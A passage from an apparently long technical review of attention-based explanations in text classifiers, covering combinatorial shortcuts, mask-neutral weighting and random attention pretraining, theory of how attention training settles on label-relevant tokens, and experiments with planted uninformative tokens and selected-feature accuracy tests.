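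w = Q(S = 1) / Q(S = 1 | y, m).

Assumption 3 permits adding x to the condition in the denominator. Applying Bayes' theorem again, together with assumption 1, gives

w = Q(x, y, m) / P(x, y, m).

Multiplying the loss by w and averaging over P cancels P and leaves an average over Q:

E_P[w · L(f(x⊙m), y)] = E_Q[L(f(x⊙m), y)].

The weighted loss is therefore an unbiased estimate of the ordinary loss in a world where mask and label are independent.

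Bai and colleagues warn that the assumptions may fail, in particular because the text may influence selection even when the label and mask are given. However, if every mask occurs with both labels, defining Q as P with the weights applied satisfies all four assumptions. The proof is then correct, but this Q may not be the distribution of interest.

Under Assumption 3, texts with the same label and mask have the same distribution in Q as in P. Attention computes the mask from the text, so each text has one mask in P and the same mask in Q. Weighting changes how much each pair of text and mask counts, but it can't create new pairs. A real randomised trial would create them, for example by showing the later layers the first word of a review in which attention had highlighted the last. Bai and colleagues say that the mask would ideally be independent of both text and label, but they consider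 that intractable and settle for independence from the label.

### The weights in a worked example

Suppose there are 2,000 reviews, half of them positive. Attention highlights the first word in 90% of the positive reviews and 10% of the negative ones, and the last word in the rest. Of the 1,000 reviews with the first word highlighted, 900 are positive, so guessing "positive" from the mask alone is correct for 90% of them.

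Each of the 900 positive reviews gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.9, or 0.556. Each of the 100 negative ones gets 0.5 / 0.1, or 5. The weighted totals are 900 × 0.556 = 500 and 100 × 5 = 500, so the classes balance and the mask no longer predicts the label. The total weight of the group is still 1,000, as assumption 4 requires.

Balancing the classes reduces precision, because 100 reviews now carry half of the total weight and any peculiarities in them count five times as much. A standard measure of the loss is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², which is the number of equally weighted examples that would give about the same precision. With balanced classes, if a share p of the reviews with a given mask are positive, the effective sample size is 4p(1 − p) times the actual sample size.

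| How often the mask occurs in positive and negative reviews | Weight if positive | Weight if negative | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 0.833 | 1.25 | 96% |
| 90% and 10% | 0.556 | 5 | 36% |
| 99% and 1% | 0.505 | 50 | 4% |
| 100% and 0% | 0.5 | undefined | none for negatives |

The method fails at 100% and 0%. No negative review has this mask, so there are none to give extra weight to. Every review with the mask is positive under any weighting, so the shortcut remains unchanged. Assumption 3 excludes this case by requiring that every combination have some chance of selection.

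Timing matters because joint training pushes towards that extreme, and adding the weights after the classifier has learned a perfect shortcut would achieve nothing. At 60% and 40%, where the previous section's sketch of an emerging shortcut began, mild weights remove the mask's advantage with almost no downside. If the correction adjusts from the start as the shortcut develops, the extreme case may never arise.

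### Estimating the weights while attention changes

To compute the weights, one has to know P(y | m). In the earlier work on toxic comments, the identity terms were a fixed property of the dataset. Zhang and colleagues could therefore estimate the equivalent probability once, by repeatedly training a classifier on most of the data and applying it to the rest. Masks, however, change with every update to the attention layer. Bai and colleagues train an additional classifier that receives only the mask and predicts the label, and they alternate between this classifier and the rest of the model:

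1. The attention layer produces masks for some training texts.
2. The mask classifier learns to predict the labels from these masks.
3. Its output supplies P(y | m), and so a weight for each example.
4. The attention and downstream layers train on the weighted loss. This changes the masks, and the cycle starts again.

The mask classifier has to be accurate as well as up to date. Suppose attention has reached the 90% and 10% pattern while the classifier still estimates 60% and 40%. The weighted totals are then 750 positive and 125 negative, so 86% of the weight behind this mask is positive and most of the shortcut remains. If the classifier is overconfident and estimates 99% and 1%, the totals are about 455 and 5,000, and the correction has created the opposite shortcut, in which the mask predicts a *negative* label. Bai and colleagues say that the method may need careful tuning for this reason.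 Soft masks make the task harder because almost every text has a unique set of weights, so the classifier can't rely on counting the labels that occur with each mask.

Bai and colleagues report that weighting was more stable with simple predictors, while pretraining worked better with powerful ones, which makes sense if the predictor has to handle countless masks. They also expect pretraining to suit text better than images, since a few random words often reveal a review's sentiment but a few random pixels rarely identify a picture. Their results, described later with the tests that keep only the selected features, fit that expectation.

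### What the two methods leave undone

Weighting makes the label independent of the mask, but the downstream layers receive the mask combined with the text. Suppose that every review contains one "the" and one "a", in random positions, and that attention highlights "the" in positive reviews and "a" in negative ones. The highlighted position doesn't predict the label, so P(y | m) is 0.5 for every mask and every weight is 1. Yet the downstream layers can infer the label from the highlighted word with perfect accuracy. Mask-neutral learning would not remove this shortcut, even with exact estimates of P(y | m). Random pretraining prevents it, because each of the two words then appears alone equally often with both labels. Bai and colleagues claim only that weighting can "partially" mitigate combinatorial shortcuts.

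Pretraining produces a different, and possibly less accurate, classifier than joint training would, because the frozen layers never adapt to the masks that attention eventually produces. The pretrained classifier's attention weights therefore cannot be used to explain an ordinary, jointly trained classifier. This matters less for L2X, which leaves the network being explained unchanged.

Neither method removes a correlation in the dataset. Random pretraining still lets attention highlight "Lindqvist", since 90% of the reviews that mention the name are positive. Mask-neutral learning also does so if the name's position doesn't predict the label, since all its weights are then 1.

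The older form of the weighting can remove this correlation, so that the name no longer predicts the label. If z records whether a review mentions Lindqvist, then w = P(y) / P(y | z) gives a weight of 0.556 to positive reviews that mention the name and 5 to negative ones, as in the worked example. But this requires someone to suspect the name first. Zhang and colleagues began with a predefined list of identity terms, which cannot cover a correlation that nobody has noticed.

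## Theory: when learned attention settles on label-relevant tokens

Joint training can produce a combinatorial shortcut, but attention often ends up on useful words, even though the training objective doesn't require it to. Several theoretical papers try to explain why, and most of their explanations depend on the order in which the parts of a network learn.

### Word associations come first

Snell, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns*, describe ordinary training as two stages. At the start, attention gives every token about the same weight, so the output layer receives a plain average of the encoded vectors. The output layer learns from these averages which words go with which label. Later, attention shifts toward words that the output layer already associates with the correct label.

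They measure these associations with a "lexical probe". In a classifier that outputs σ(w·Σmᵢhᵢ), where σ converts any number into a probability, the probe for token i is

βᵢ = σ((2y − 1) w·hᵢ),

with y = 1 for a positive label and y = 0 for a negative one. It is the probability that the classifier would give to the correct label if all the attention weight were on token i.

Suppose that in the review of the Lindqvist film, the probe is 0.95 for "superb" and 0.5 for the other six tokens. With equal weights, the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.60. Raising the weight on "superb" to 0.65 increases this probability to 0.87, so training raises that weight. If the probe were the same for every token, changing the attention weights would not change the prediction, and attention would get no training signal.

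To test this account, Snell and colleagues trained one BiLSTM classifier normally and another with its attention weights frozen at equal values. They then measured how often the word with the most attention in the first classifier ranked in the top 5% of words according to the probe in the second. In a separate experiment, they trained only the attention, keeping all other parameters frozen at their random starting values, and compared it with normally trained attention in the same way.

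| Dataset | Agreement with the probe under equal weights | Agreement with attention trained on random frozen layers | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 53% | 9% | 5% |
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) | 20% | 14% | 8% |
| AG News | 39% | 17% | 6% |
| 20 Newsgroups | 65% | 19% | 5% |
| Amazon reviews | 52% | 15% | 6% |
| Yelp reviews | 18% | 8% | 6% |

The classifier with equal weights never learned attention, yet its word associations predicted much better than chance where normal attention would go. On IMDB, the normal classifier's attention matched its own probe only slightly more often, 60% of the time. The figure for SST is low partly because the test is strict. SST texts are single sentences with a median of 17 words, so the top 5% is usually just one word.

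These figures make agreement look somewhat better than it was. Agreement rose and then fell during training, and Snell and colleagues report the highest value. They also left out a dataset of text-message spam because the attention from two training runs was consistently only weakly correlated. Even at 53% agreement, the top word in many reviews had only a modest association with the correct label. The experiment can't show whether a shortcut, mixing by the encoder or something else was responsible.

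Attention learned little when the frozen layers were random and the output layer had no useful associations to follow, which shows that the order of learning matters. This isn't evidence against random attention pretraining, which freezes the downstream layers only after they have learned.

Snell and colleagues also designed a task in which word associations can't form. A network had to copy sequences of 40 words, and every sequence contained the same 40 words in a different order. Each input word therefore occurred equally often with every output word, so the network couldn't learn from equal attention weights which word to copy where. It sometimes failed to learn the task. In a control experiment, each sequence contained 40 words drawn from a vocabulary of 60, and the network learned to copy from all 20 random starting points. The network was therefore capable of copying, and the earlier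 failures came from training. Some runs on the original task also succeeded, so learning word associations first helps but isn't strictly necessary.

### Output layer first, attention second

*Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (Han and Ghoshdastidar, 2026) proves a version of this for a small transformer with one attention layer and a linear output layer. The network has to decide whether a sequence contains a particular symbol. Taking one gradient step on the output layer, then one large step on attention, and then training the output layer further can reduce the loss to any desired level. Training only one of the two layers fails for at least one choice of symbol. Starting from equal weights, taking one attention step and then training the output layer also fails for at least one choice.

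They also ran experiments with an alphabet of 50 symbols, including a harder task in which the sequence had to contain two particular symbols. The table shows average test accuracy over 50 runs.

| What trains, in order | One symbol | Two symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Both layers together | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Attention only | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| Output layer only | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Attention, then output layer | 0.76 | 0.91 |
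| Output layer, attention, output layer | 1.00 | 0.93 |

When both layers trained together on the one-symbol task, attention barely changed until the output layer had begun to separate the target symbol from the others. This order wasn't necessary in the two-symbol task, which used a network with four attention heads. Han and Ghoshdastidar suggest that some heads' random output weights favoured a target symbol from the start. The order may therefore matter less in networks with many heads.

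A partly trained output layer can also direct attention away from label-relevant tokens. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification* (Barnfield, Cui and Lu, 2025) studies a setting where positive examples contain a weak pattern in a few noisy tokens and negative examples contain only noise. After one gradient step, the output weights point partly towards the pattern, while the attention weights are still equal. The second step aligns attention with the pattern, but the alignment can be negative, which gives the informative tokens *less* weight. Positive examples push attention towards tokens that resemble the pattern, while negative examples push it away, because any resemblance there is noise that makes the prediction worse. Which effect is larger depends on the share of positive examples, the loss function and the step sizes, among other things.

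These results suggest that ordinary training begins with a brief, accidental form of random attention pretraining. While the attention weights are equal, they carry no information about the label, so the output layer can learn only from the words. A shortcut that emerges later has to compete with the associations already learned between words and labels. This fits the earlier suggestion that shortcuts should take longer to develop in tasks with strong single-word clues.

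The resemblance is limited, however. The output layer can still change once attention starts to move, so a shortcut can displace the word associations. The output layer has also trained only on averages of whole texts, whereas random masks would have trained it on small selections from them.

Prolonging the first stage may not help either. Snell and colleagues trained a classifier with equal weights to detect one keyword in sequences of 40 tokens. The probe was highest at the keyword's position at first, but after longer training it was highest at the last position, because the LSTM encoder had carried the information there. Encoders trained with equal weights can therefore copy evidence into other vectors, as they might with random masks.

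### When each text has one relevant token

Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens*, derive more exactly what a network learns about each word. Their classifier has no encoder. It computes

f(X) = Σᵢ mᵢ (E_{xᵢ}·v), with mᵢ = exp(p·E_{xᵢ}) / Σⱼ exp(p·E_{xⱼ}).

Here E_s is the embedding of token s, p is a vector that determines the attention weights, and v is the output vector. Training adjusts p and the embeddings, but v stays fixed. A positive value of f means a positive label.

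For a dataset of n texts with T tokens each, they define the signed frequency of a token as

α_s = (occurrences in positive texts − occurrences in negative texts) / nT.

They prove that after one gradient step with step size η, starting from small random embeddings,

E_s ≈ E_s(0) + (η/2) α_s v.

At the start, every token has a weight of about 1/T, and the classifier gives each label a probability of about one half. Each occurrence of a token in a positive text shifts its embedding along v by about η/(2nT), and each occurrence in a negative text shifts it back by the same amount. The formula is the sum of these shifts. The attention vector p hardly changes in this step, so here too the model learns word associations before it learns attention.

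The formula applies to any dataset, including one with a misleading correlation. Consider four reviews:

- Positive: "great new Lindqvist film"
- Positive: "great old Lindqvist film"
- Negative: "dull new crime film"
- Negative: "dull old crime film"

There are 16 tokens. "Great" and "Lindqvist" each occur twice in positive reviews and never in negative ones, so both have α_s = 2/16 = 0.125. "Dull" and "crime" have α_s = −0.125, and the other words have α_s = 0. After one step, the embeddings of "great" and "Lindqvist" have moved the same distance along v. Apart from small random differences in their starting values, the two words now have the same effect on the output, so the prediction doesn't depend on how attention divides its weight between them. Training therefore doesn't systematically favour the word that expresses the reviewer's opinion over the director's name.

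Only different data could separate "Lindqvist" from "great". If the third review were "dull new Lindqvist film", α_s would fall to 0.0625 for "Lindqvist" and stay at 0.125 for "great".

Signed frequency also depends on how common a word is. If "the" occurs 1,000 times in positive reviews and 900 times in negative ones, the difference is 100. If "superb" occurs 19 times in positive reviews and once in a negative one, the difference is 18. The first step therefore moves the embedding of "the" more than five times as far, although "superb" is a much better clue.

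Wu and colleagues' main theorem covers training after the first step, when the embeddings stay fixed and only p continues to train. It assumes that each text contains exactly one relevant token, which occurs only with that text's label, and that every other token has α_s = 0. If the direction of p converges, the relevant token in each text scores at least as high as every other token in that text. A further condition rules out ties. The theorem does not cover the four reviews above because each contains two relevant tokens, so only the one-step formula applies to them.

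The theorem's conditions are also far from practical. Even for four texts of four tokens each, they require embeddings with more than 10⁶³ dimensions. This requirement is sufficient but not necessary, and real networks of ordinary size behaved similarly. When Wu and colleagues trained all the parameters on IMDB and Yelp reviews, words that occurred more often with one label than another tended to have higher attention scores. This was also true in a two-layer model.

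Neither the theorem nor these experiments are a good test for combinatorial shortcuts, though. The theorem covers attention trained on fixed embeddings that the network learned while the attention weights were nearly equal, so it supports training in stages more than joint training. Each token's attention score also depends only on the token itself. If "the" and the full stop occur in every review, the ratio between their weights is the same in every review, so the network can't shift weight from one to the other to signal the label. Han and Ghoshdastidar's network has the same restriction, but a BiLSTM classifier doesn't, because it computes attention scores from vectors that already reflect the surrounding words.

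In the experiments, Wu and colleagues removed punctuation and common words such as "the" before training. This is standard practice, but it removed the tokens that could most easily have carried a code.

### Earlier results with a fixed output layer

Two papers from 2023 had already shown that attention can concentrate on useful tokens when the output weights don't change. One of them, *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism* (Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues, 2023), gives each token x a score γ = Y(v·x), where Y is 1 for a positive label and −1 for a negative one. The score is high when the fixed output vector v links the token to the correct label. The paper proves that gradient descent, from a suitable starting point, concentrates attention on tokens that score higher than certain neighbours. It is guaranteed to find the highest-scoring token only in restricted cases, such as a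 single training text whose other tokens all have equal scores.

This result depends entirely on v. If v already links "The" to positive reviews and the full stop to negative ones more strongly than any other tokens, attention settles on those shortcut tokens under the theory.

Tarzanagh and colleagues also consider optimising v and attention together, but leave gradient descent for this case as an open problem. In this case, the best tokens are those that let v separate the labels by the widest margin, and a shortcut does very well. Suppose all embeddings have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, and that attention scores can depend on context, as their results allow. Selecting "The" in every positive review and the full stop in every negative one gives a margin of 1/√2, about 0.71, while selecting 50 different positive words and 50 different negative ones gives only 1/√100,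 or 0.10, because v has to separate all 100 words at once.

This comparison shows that a preference for wide margins doesn't protect against shortcuts, but it doesn't prove that training would reach this one. The theorem requires a unique best selection, and there isn't one here because swapping the roles of "The" and the full stop would give the same margin.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Theoretical Understanding of Shallow Vision Transformers*, analyse image classifiers whose tokens are image patches. The label depends on which of two patterns appears in more patches, and all other patterns are irrelevant. The final layer keeps its random starting weights while the rest of the network trains. They prove that nearly all the attention weight eventually falls on patches with the more common of the two patterns, provided that the network starts from reasonably good weights and that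 there are enough of these patches relative to those with the less common one.

The theory specifies in advance which tokens are relevant to the label, so it can't show what happens when an irrelevant pattern correlates with the label. Li and colleagues tested this case by training classifiers to distinguish birds from airplanes. Plants appeared in the background of 90% of the birds and 10% of the airplanes in the training data, but half of each class in the test data. Removing background patches improved test accuracy. Ordinary attention had therefore not neutralised the background, although removing it may also have helped by reducing clutter.

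### Bracket languages, where many attention patterns work

Other theoretical work suggests that attention need not settle on any particular tokens. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2023) studied transformers that predict the next symbol in sequences of nested brackets. After "[", for example, the only closing bracket allowed is "]". The natural way to find it is to look for the last unmatched open bracket, so one might expect attention to fall on "[".

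Wen and colleagues show that this isn't necessary. They consider two-layer transformers whose first layer represents each bracket by its type and depth of nesting. Under some technical conditions, optimal prediction at every length requires the contributions of each matched pair to cancel out. In the example, "(" and ")" must cancel, leaving "[" for the feed-forward network after the attention layer to identify. Many attention patterns meet this condition, including equal weights for every token. A nearly optimal transformer only has to meet it approximately.

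Trained networks varied widely. All of them predicted closing brackets with at least 97% accuracy, but most didn't attend mainly to the last unmatched bracket. Wen and colleagues compared attention maps from 40 random starting points and found that the sum of squared differences between their weights averaged 2.20 with positional encodings and 2.27 without them, close to the 2.85 for randomly generated maps. When they restricted the first layer to represent only type and depth, the average fell to 0.24 for one choice of representation. Training then produced similar patterns each time, even though many others would have worked.

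The results for brackets and the positive results rest on different assumptions, so they don't contradict each other. One difference is what comes after attention. Wu and colleagues use a linear output, so a relevant word among 200 others has little effect until its weight increases. Wen and colleagues use a feed-forward network that can recover information from an average. Such a network could also solve Han and Ghoshdastidar's one-symbol task with equal attention weights, at least for sequences of up to 100 symbols. The target's share of the average would be zero if absent and at least 0.01 if present, and a nonlinear network can learn to tell these apart.

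The tasks also differ, since Wu and colleagues assume one relevant token per text, while the correct closing bracket depends on how all the earlier brackets pair up. The theorems about brackets describe which solutions exist, whereas the positive theorems describe where training leads from particular starting points. The experiments with brackets partly address this difference, since ordinary training did reach many different solutions.

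A BiLSTM classifier with a linear output layer resembles the positive theory after the attention step, but its encoder mixes tokens before that step. A full transformer is further from the theory because it mixes tokens in every layer and has feed-forward networks after attention. Transformers also often have attention sinks, which are single tokens that receive the most weight, such as a start-of-text marker or a punctuation mark. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) suggests that sinks can result from how softmax behaves during training. If so, a full stop could receive a large weight even when it isn't relevant to the label and the mask doesn't encode the label.

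## Controlled experiments: data in which the right tokens are known

Nobody can say exactly which words in an ordinary film review a classifier ought to use. Researchers can create data in which this is known by adding tokens that carry no information, or by making a few chosen features the only ones that predict the label. Bai and colleagues added uninformative tokens to show that combinatorial shortcuts exist, then used the same data to test their two remedies.

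### Four tokens that carry no information

Bai and colleagues trained classifiers on IMDB film reviews. The attention layer had access to an encoding of the whole review, but it could put weight on only nine tokens: the first five tokens of the review, and "A", "B", "C" and "D", which appeared in every review. An encoder then combined the nine weighted vectors. One version added them up (pooling), and the other used a recurrent convolutional network, which processes them in order. The embeddings came from GloVe, a widely used set of pretrained word vectors, and stayed fixed so that training could not encode the label in them.

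The table shows the share of attention that went to the four added tokens, averaged over ten runs. If all nine tokens had equal weights, the added tokens would get 44%.

| Training | Pooling, positive reviews | Pooling, negative reviews | Recurrent, positive reviews | Recurrent, negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary joint training | 68.3% | 93.5% | 17.0% | 85.2% |
| Random attention pretraining | 6.9% | 20.6% | 2.6% | 15.7% |
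| Mask-neutral learning | 6.5% | 6.7% | 20.5% | 20.8% |

Under joint training with pooling, "A" received 68.0% of the weight in positive reviews and 0.1% in negative ones. "B", "C" and "D" together received 93.4% in negative reviews and almost nothing in positive ones. The downstream layers could therefore predict the label from which letter received the weight. With the recurrent encoder, the 17.0% for positive reviews is well below 44%, but the difference from the 85.2% for negative reviews still reveals the label. The gap between the two classes is better evidence of a shortcut than either figure alone.

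Under this restriction, the model could probably predict the label well only by signalling it through the mask. An opening such as "I saw this film when" reveals little about the reviewer's opinion, but the attention layer had access to everything that followed. An ordinary classifier can put its weight on "superb" wherever the word occurs, so encoding the label in the mask would help it much less. The experiment doesn't show how common this shortcut is in ordinary classifiers.

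Each letter played a similar role in every run, which Bai and colleagues attribute to a slight asymmetry in GloVe. The vector for "A" is a little closer to "good" than to "bad", and the other three are closer to "bad". This asymmetry doesn't account for the result by itself, because all four letters occur in every review and can help prediction only if their weights vary with the label. But it may have made the shortcut easier to learn, since training could amplify an existing difference.

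Both remedies greatly reduced the attention on the letters, though in different ways. Mask-neutral learning nearly eliminated the gap between the classes, as its theory predicts. With the recurrent encoder, the gap fell from 68 percentage points to 0.3. However, attention on the letters in positive reviews rose slightly, from 17.0% to 20.5%, so about a fifth of it still went to useless tokens. The weighting removes the reward for a code but doesn't directly penalise attention to uninformative tokens.

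Pretraining worked better than weighting with the recurrent encoder but worse with pooling, and it left a gap in both cases. With pooling, most of the gap came from "C", which received 20.2% of the attention in negative reviews and 2.3% in positive ones. One possible cause is an estimation error in the frozen layers. If "C" resembles "bad" in GloVe, a simple output layer that has learned to score "bad" as negative may give "C" a slightly negative score too.

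Some of the remaining attention may be correct by Bai and colleagues' definition of the ideal mask. If a negative review opens with "Great actors cannot save this", highlighting "Great" would push the prediction toward positive, so highlighting a neutral letter instead may give a lower loss. The best achievable figure may therefore not be zero.

These results have other gaps. Bai and colleagues measured attention on the training reviews, to see how the models fitted the data, and their tables for this experiment give no accuracy figures. A sharp drop in accuracy once the letters lost their weight would have confirmed that the predictions depended on the code and shown how much the remedies reduced performance. The averages could also hide codes that differ between runs, for example if "C" stood for positive in five runs and negative in the other five. Low attention on the letters means only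 that the weight went to the first five words, possibly to an uninformative one such as "The".

### A feature that decides which others matter

Jethani and colleagues tested whether selectors omit a branching feature, like troponin in the earlier example. They created three datasets in which each example is eleven random numbers. The sign of the eleventh determines which of two formulas gives the probability of the label, and each formula uses two or four of the other numbers. A complete explanation therefore includes the eleventh number and the inputs to the formula that applies.

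They compared REAL-X, whose predictor learns only from random masks, with three jointly trained methods: L2X, INVASE (whose objective penalises each selected feature) and BASE-X. BASE-X is a control that uses REAL-X's optimisation method and type of penalty but trains the predictor on the selector's own masks. Each cell below gives the results for the three datasets in order.

| Method | Branching feature selected | Relevant features selected | Irrelevant share of the selection |
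|---|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 100%, 100%, 100% | 98.4%, 96.7%, 93.5% | 10.7%, 6.3%, 2.6% |
| L2X | 24.3%, 31.2%, 61.5% | 78.5%, 81.1%, 81.0% | 22.0%, 20.2%, 19.0% |
| INVASE | 41.1%, 47.2%, 37.6% | 80.6%, 80.4%, 86.3% | 1.3%, 3.1%, 1.1% |
| BASE-X | 35.0%, 24.5%, 27.2% | 84.7%, 75.6%, 83.5% | 1.3%, 1.6%, 1.1% |

REAL-X always selected the branching feature. BASE-X did so in about a third of cases or fewer, so REAL-X's success is unlikely to come from its optimisation method. On the first dataset, INVASE's selections gave an AUROC of 0.803 with its own predictor but only 0.740 with EVAL-X, the evaluator trained on random masks. INVASE's predictor had evidently learned to use information from which features were selected, as well as from their values. For REAL-X, the AUROC dropped only from 0.782 to 0.774.

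REAL-X also selected more irrelevant features than INVASE and BASE-X did. On the first dataset, about one in nine of its selected features was irrelevant, compared with one in 77 for the other two. Jethani and colleagues attribute this to the requirement that REAL-X predict well from random selections. The penalties may also have contributed, since a lower penalty does less to discourage selecting useless features. For each method, they chose the setting with the highest accuracy, which gave REAL-X a penalty of 0.05 per feature on the first dataset, compared with 0.2 for INVASE and 0.15 for BASE-X.

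The low penalty may also matter for the 100% figure. In the earlier example with three coin flips, a penalty above 0.12 made it best to hide the deciding coin, even with exact estimates. The threshold would be different here, but a user who raised the penalty far enough to get shorter explanations could lose the branching feature again.

L2X's share of irrelevant features is high partly because of the number of features it had to select. On the first two datasets it had to select four, but half of the examples have only three relevant features, so at least 12.5% of its selections must be irrelevant on average. On the third dataset every example has five relevant features and L2X selected five, so its 19.0% share of irrelevant features there comes from mistakes.

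### Articles as the only clue

The numerical datasets test hard selectors, but the 2019 dispute was about soft attention in text classifiers. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, tested both hard selectors and soft attention on modified beer reviews. They gave 12,000 reviews random labels, which made the original text useless for prediction. They then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. A classifier that ignores the articles has an expected accuracy of only 50% and practically no chance of reaching 97% on 1,000 test reviews, so any classifier that scores this high must be using the articles.

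The BiLSTM classifier with attention exceeded 97% accuracy, yet it placed only 8.6% of its attention on articles, the only words in the data that indicated the label. Articles made up 7.9% of the words, so the heatmap barely distinguished them from the rest.

In two further versions, only the articles in one half of each review depended on the label. All the articles in the other half became either "a" or "the", chosen at random. Zhou and colleagues trained each version eleven times, and accuracy was always over 97%. The table shows the average attention and its standard deviation across runs. The figures in brackets are each group's share of all words.

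| Location of the informative articles | Attention on informative articles | Attention on uninformative articles |
|---|---|---|
| Whole review | 10.3% ± 2.4 (7.9%) | none present |
| First half | 15.9% ± 25.7 (4.1%) | 5.9% ± 4.0 (3.8%) |
| Second half | 12.0% ± 8.4 (3.8%) | 12.6% ± 9.3 (4.1%) |

The large standard deviation in the second row matters more than the average. In one run, the classifier attended only to the informative articles, but repeating the training did not reproduce this pattern. Someone who had trained only that classifier would have concluded that attention explains its predictions very well.

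These failures may have occurred because the BiLSTM had already mixed information from the articles into the vectors of neighbouring words. A combinatorial shortcut is a less likely cause, because the articles revealed the label perfectly and the classifier did not need a code.

Attention can fail even without such mixing. Haab, Deutschmann and Rodríguez Martínez (2022), in *Is Attention Interpretation?*, trained networks on sets of 250 items, such as images of handwritten digits, and encoded each item separately. In the simplest task, the label was positive if the set contained at least one item of a particular kind, such as a "3". In harder tasks, the label depended on whether two kinds occurred together. They measured how often a relevant item received more attention than an irrelevant one, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

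Average scores ranged from 0.59 to 0.84 across nine combinations of task and data, so attention was usually informative. But individual networks varied greatly. In the simplest task with numerical data, networks that differed only in their random starting point had scores as much as 0.74 apart. Every network examined in that task had perfect validation accuracy, so high accuracy did not indicate whether the attention made sense.

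In the poor networks, attention was close to uniform over much of the data. As with the bracket languages, an average may have been enough to predict the label. In Haab and colleagues' simplest task, about half the items in a positive set were relevant, so even equal weights would have left a strong signal.

They recommend combining the attention of several networks. With 20 networks of different designs, the share of poor explanations fell to zero in seven of the nine combinations. In the worst combination, it fell from 69.3% to 15.3%. The combined weights are useful for finding the relevant items in the data, but they don't describe how any single network reached its prediction.

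Zhou and colleagues also tested two rationale models, in which a selector picks some words and a classifier receives only those. They trained one model's selector by reinforcement learning and the other's with a smooth approximation of the selection. When all articles were informative, both models came close to the best possible selection at nearly every selection length. The exception was the smooth model at the shortest length, where it tended to select the first few words of each review, though it still included some articles.

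In the versions with uninformative articles, the rationale models selected almost only articles, but they sometimes selected uninformative articles instead of informative ones. The model trained by reinforcement learning did this most. A reader would wrongly conclude that the uninformative articles had influenced the prediction.

Rationale models did much better than attention here, but this was an easy test of whether they avoid combinatorial shortcuts. A single article reveals the label with certainty, so encoding the label in the mask could not improve the prediction. The result therefore doesn't show that a jointly trained selector would avoid a shortcut on ordinary text.

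### Planted clues in transformers

Later studies have planted clues in data for transformers, but they test methods for explaining existing models. None of the later studies described here trained a transformer with random attention pretraining or mask-neutral learning.

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) added artificial tokens to text so that the tokens determined the label. To check that classifiers trained on this text relied on the tokens, they tested them on texts where only the tokens predicted the label. These classifiers scored close to 100%, while identical classifiers trained on the original data scored 50%. This confirms that an explanation should rank the added tokens highest.

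They tested gradients and other explanation methods, but not attention. One common method ranks tokens by the size of the gradient. With BERT, a 2018 transformer, at least 99% of the method's top-ranked tokens were correct in seven of nine datasets. With an LSTM, only about 50% were correct in six of the nine, all with two-token clues. Another method, which multiplies the gradient by the embedding, found every single-token clue in the LSTM but only 29% to 59% of them in BERT. These results add to doubts about using gradients to judge attention, as Jain and Wallace did with recurrent networks. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) similarly found that the quality of explanations differed between families of transformer models.

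Pretrained embeddings, which gave "A" its slight advantage in Bai and colleagues' experiment, can also affect explanations of transformers. For *GECOBench* (2024), Wilming, Schulze and colleagues wrote female, male and non-binary versions of 1,610 sentences that differed only in gendered words. They trained BERT to tell the versions apart, so those words were the correct explanation. Explanation methods identified them better when training updated more of BERT's layers, particularly the embeddings. Keeping embeddings fixed, as Bai and colleagues did, prevents training from encoding the label in them, but it also preserves their existing associations.

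Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) give the closest transformer counterpart to the Lindqvist example in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*. They trained GPT-2, a 2019 language model, to classify film reviews after planting one actor's name in positive reviews and another's in negative ones. The names appeared in only about 0.3% of the training reviews but had a large effect. Accuracy on positive test reviews fell from 84.1% with the original names to 54.3% with the name linked to negative reviews. Accuracy on negative test reviews fell from 69.9% to 33.4% with the name linked to positive ones.

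To find out how the names affected the prediction, the researchers ran the classifier on the same review with a planted name and with a random one. They then copied the internal values of one component at a time from the random-name run into the planted-name run. One attention head in the last layer had the largest direct effect on the label, and it gave more attention to the planted names than to random ones. The researchers also kept the random name but inserted the planted name's values into the components they had identified, which reproduced more than half of the planted name's effect on accuracy.

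The fault here is a correlation in the dataset, and this head's attention weights do show it. But Eshuijs and colleagues could identify the head only by intervening in the model.

Averaging the weights over all heads does not replace such interventions. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) describes these averages as unreliable for language models. Its method removes some of the preceding tokens, measures the effect on the output, and uses the results to learn how much each head's attention should count. The resulting scores matched those of methods that need many more removals for every new text.

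## Tests that keep only the selected features

Ordinary reviews and photographs contain no planted clues, so nobody can check an explanation of them against a known answer. A common substitute is to hide everything except the selected features and run the classifier again. Post-hoc accuracy is the share of test examples for which the classifier makes the same prediction as it did from the full input, whether or not that prediction matches the true label. For example, if the classifier wrongly labels a negative review as positive, a good selection of ten words should produce the same wrong prediction.

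Bai and colleagues used this measure to test whether random attention pretraining and mask-neutral learning improve the explanations produced by L2X, the hard selector that explains a separate model. To score a selection, they replaced each unselected word with a padding token, which normally fills out short texts, and each unselected pixel with its average value.

### Four datasets

The classifiers were small convolutional networks that chose between two classes. Two classified the sentiment of reviews, and L2X selected ten words to explain each IMDB film review and five for each Yelp review. The third distinguished 3s from 8s in the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, and L2X selected 25 pixels per image. The fourth distinguished pullovers from shirts in Fashion-MNIST, and L2X selected 64 pixels. Because the classes are about equally common, a classifier that gave the same answer to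 every masked input would score about 50%.

L2X's selector normally receives only the input. Bai and colleagues also tried giving it the classifier's prediction, and they built both remedies on that version. They compared the results with AIL (adversarial infidelity learning), an earlier method by some of the same researchers. AIL trains its selector so that the selected features predict the classifier's output well and the remaining features predict it badly. This selector also receives the classifier's prediction and gradients. The table shows average post-hoc accuracy over ten runs.

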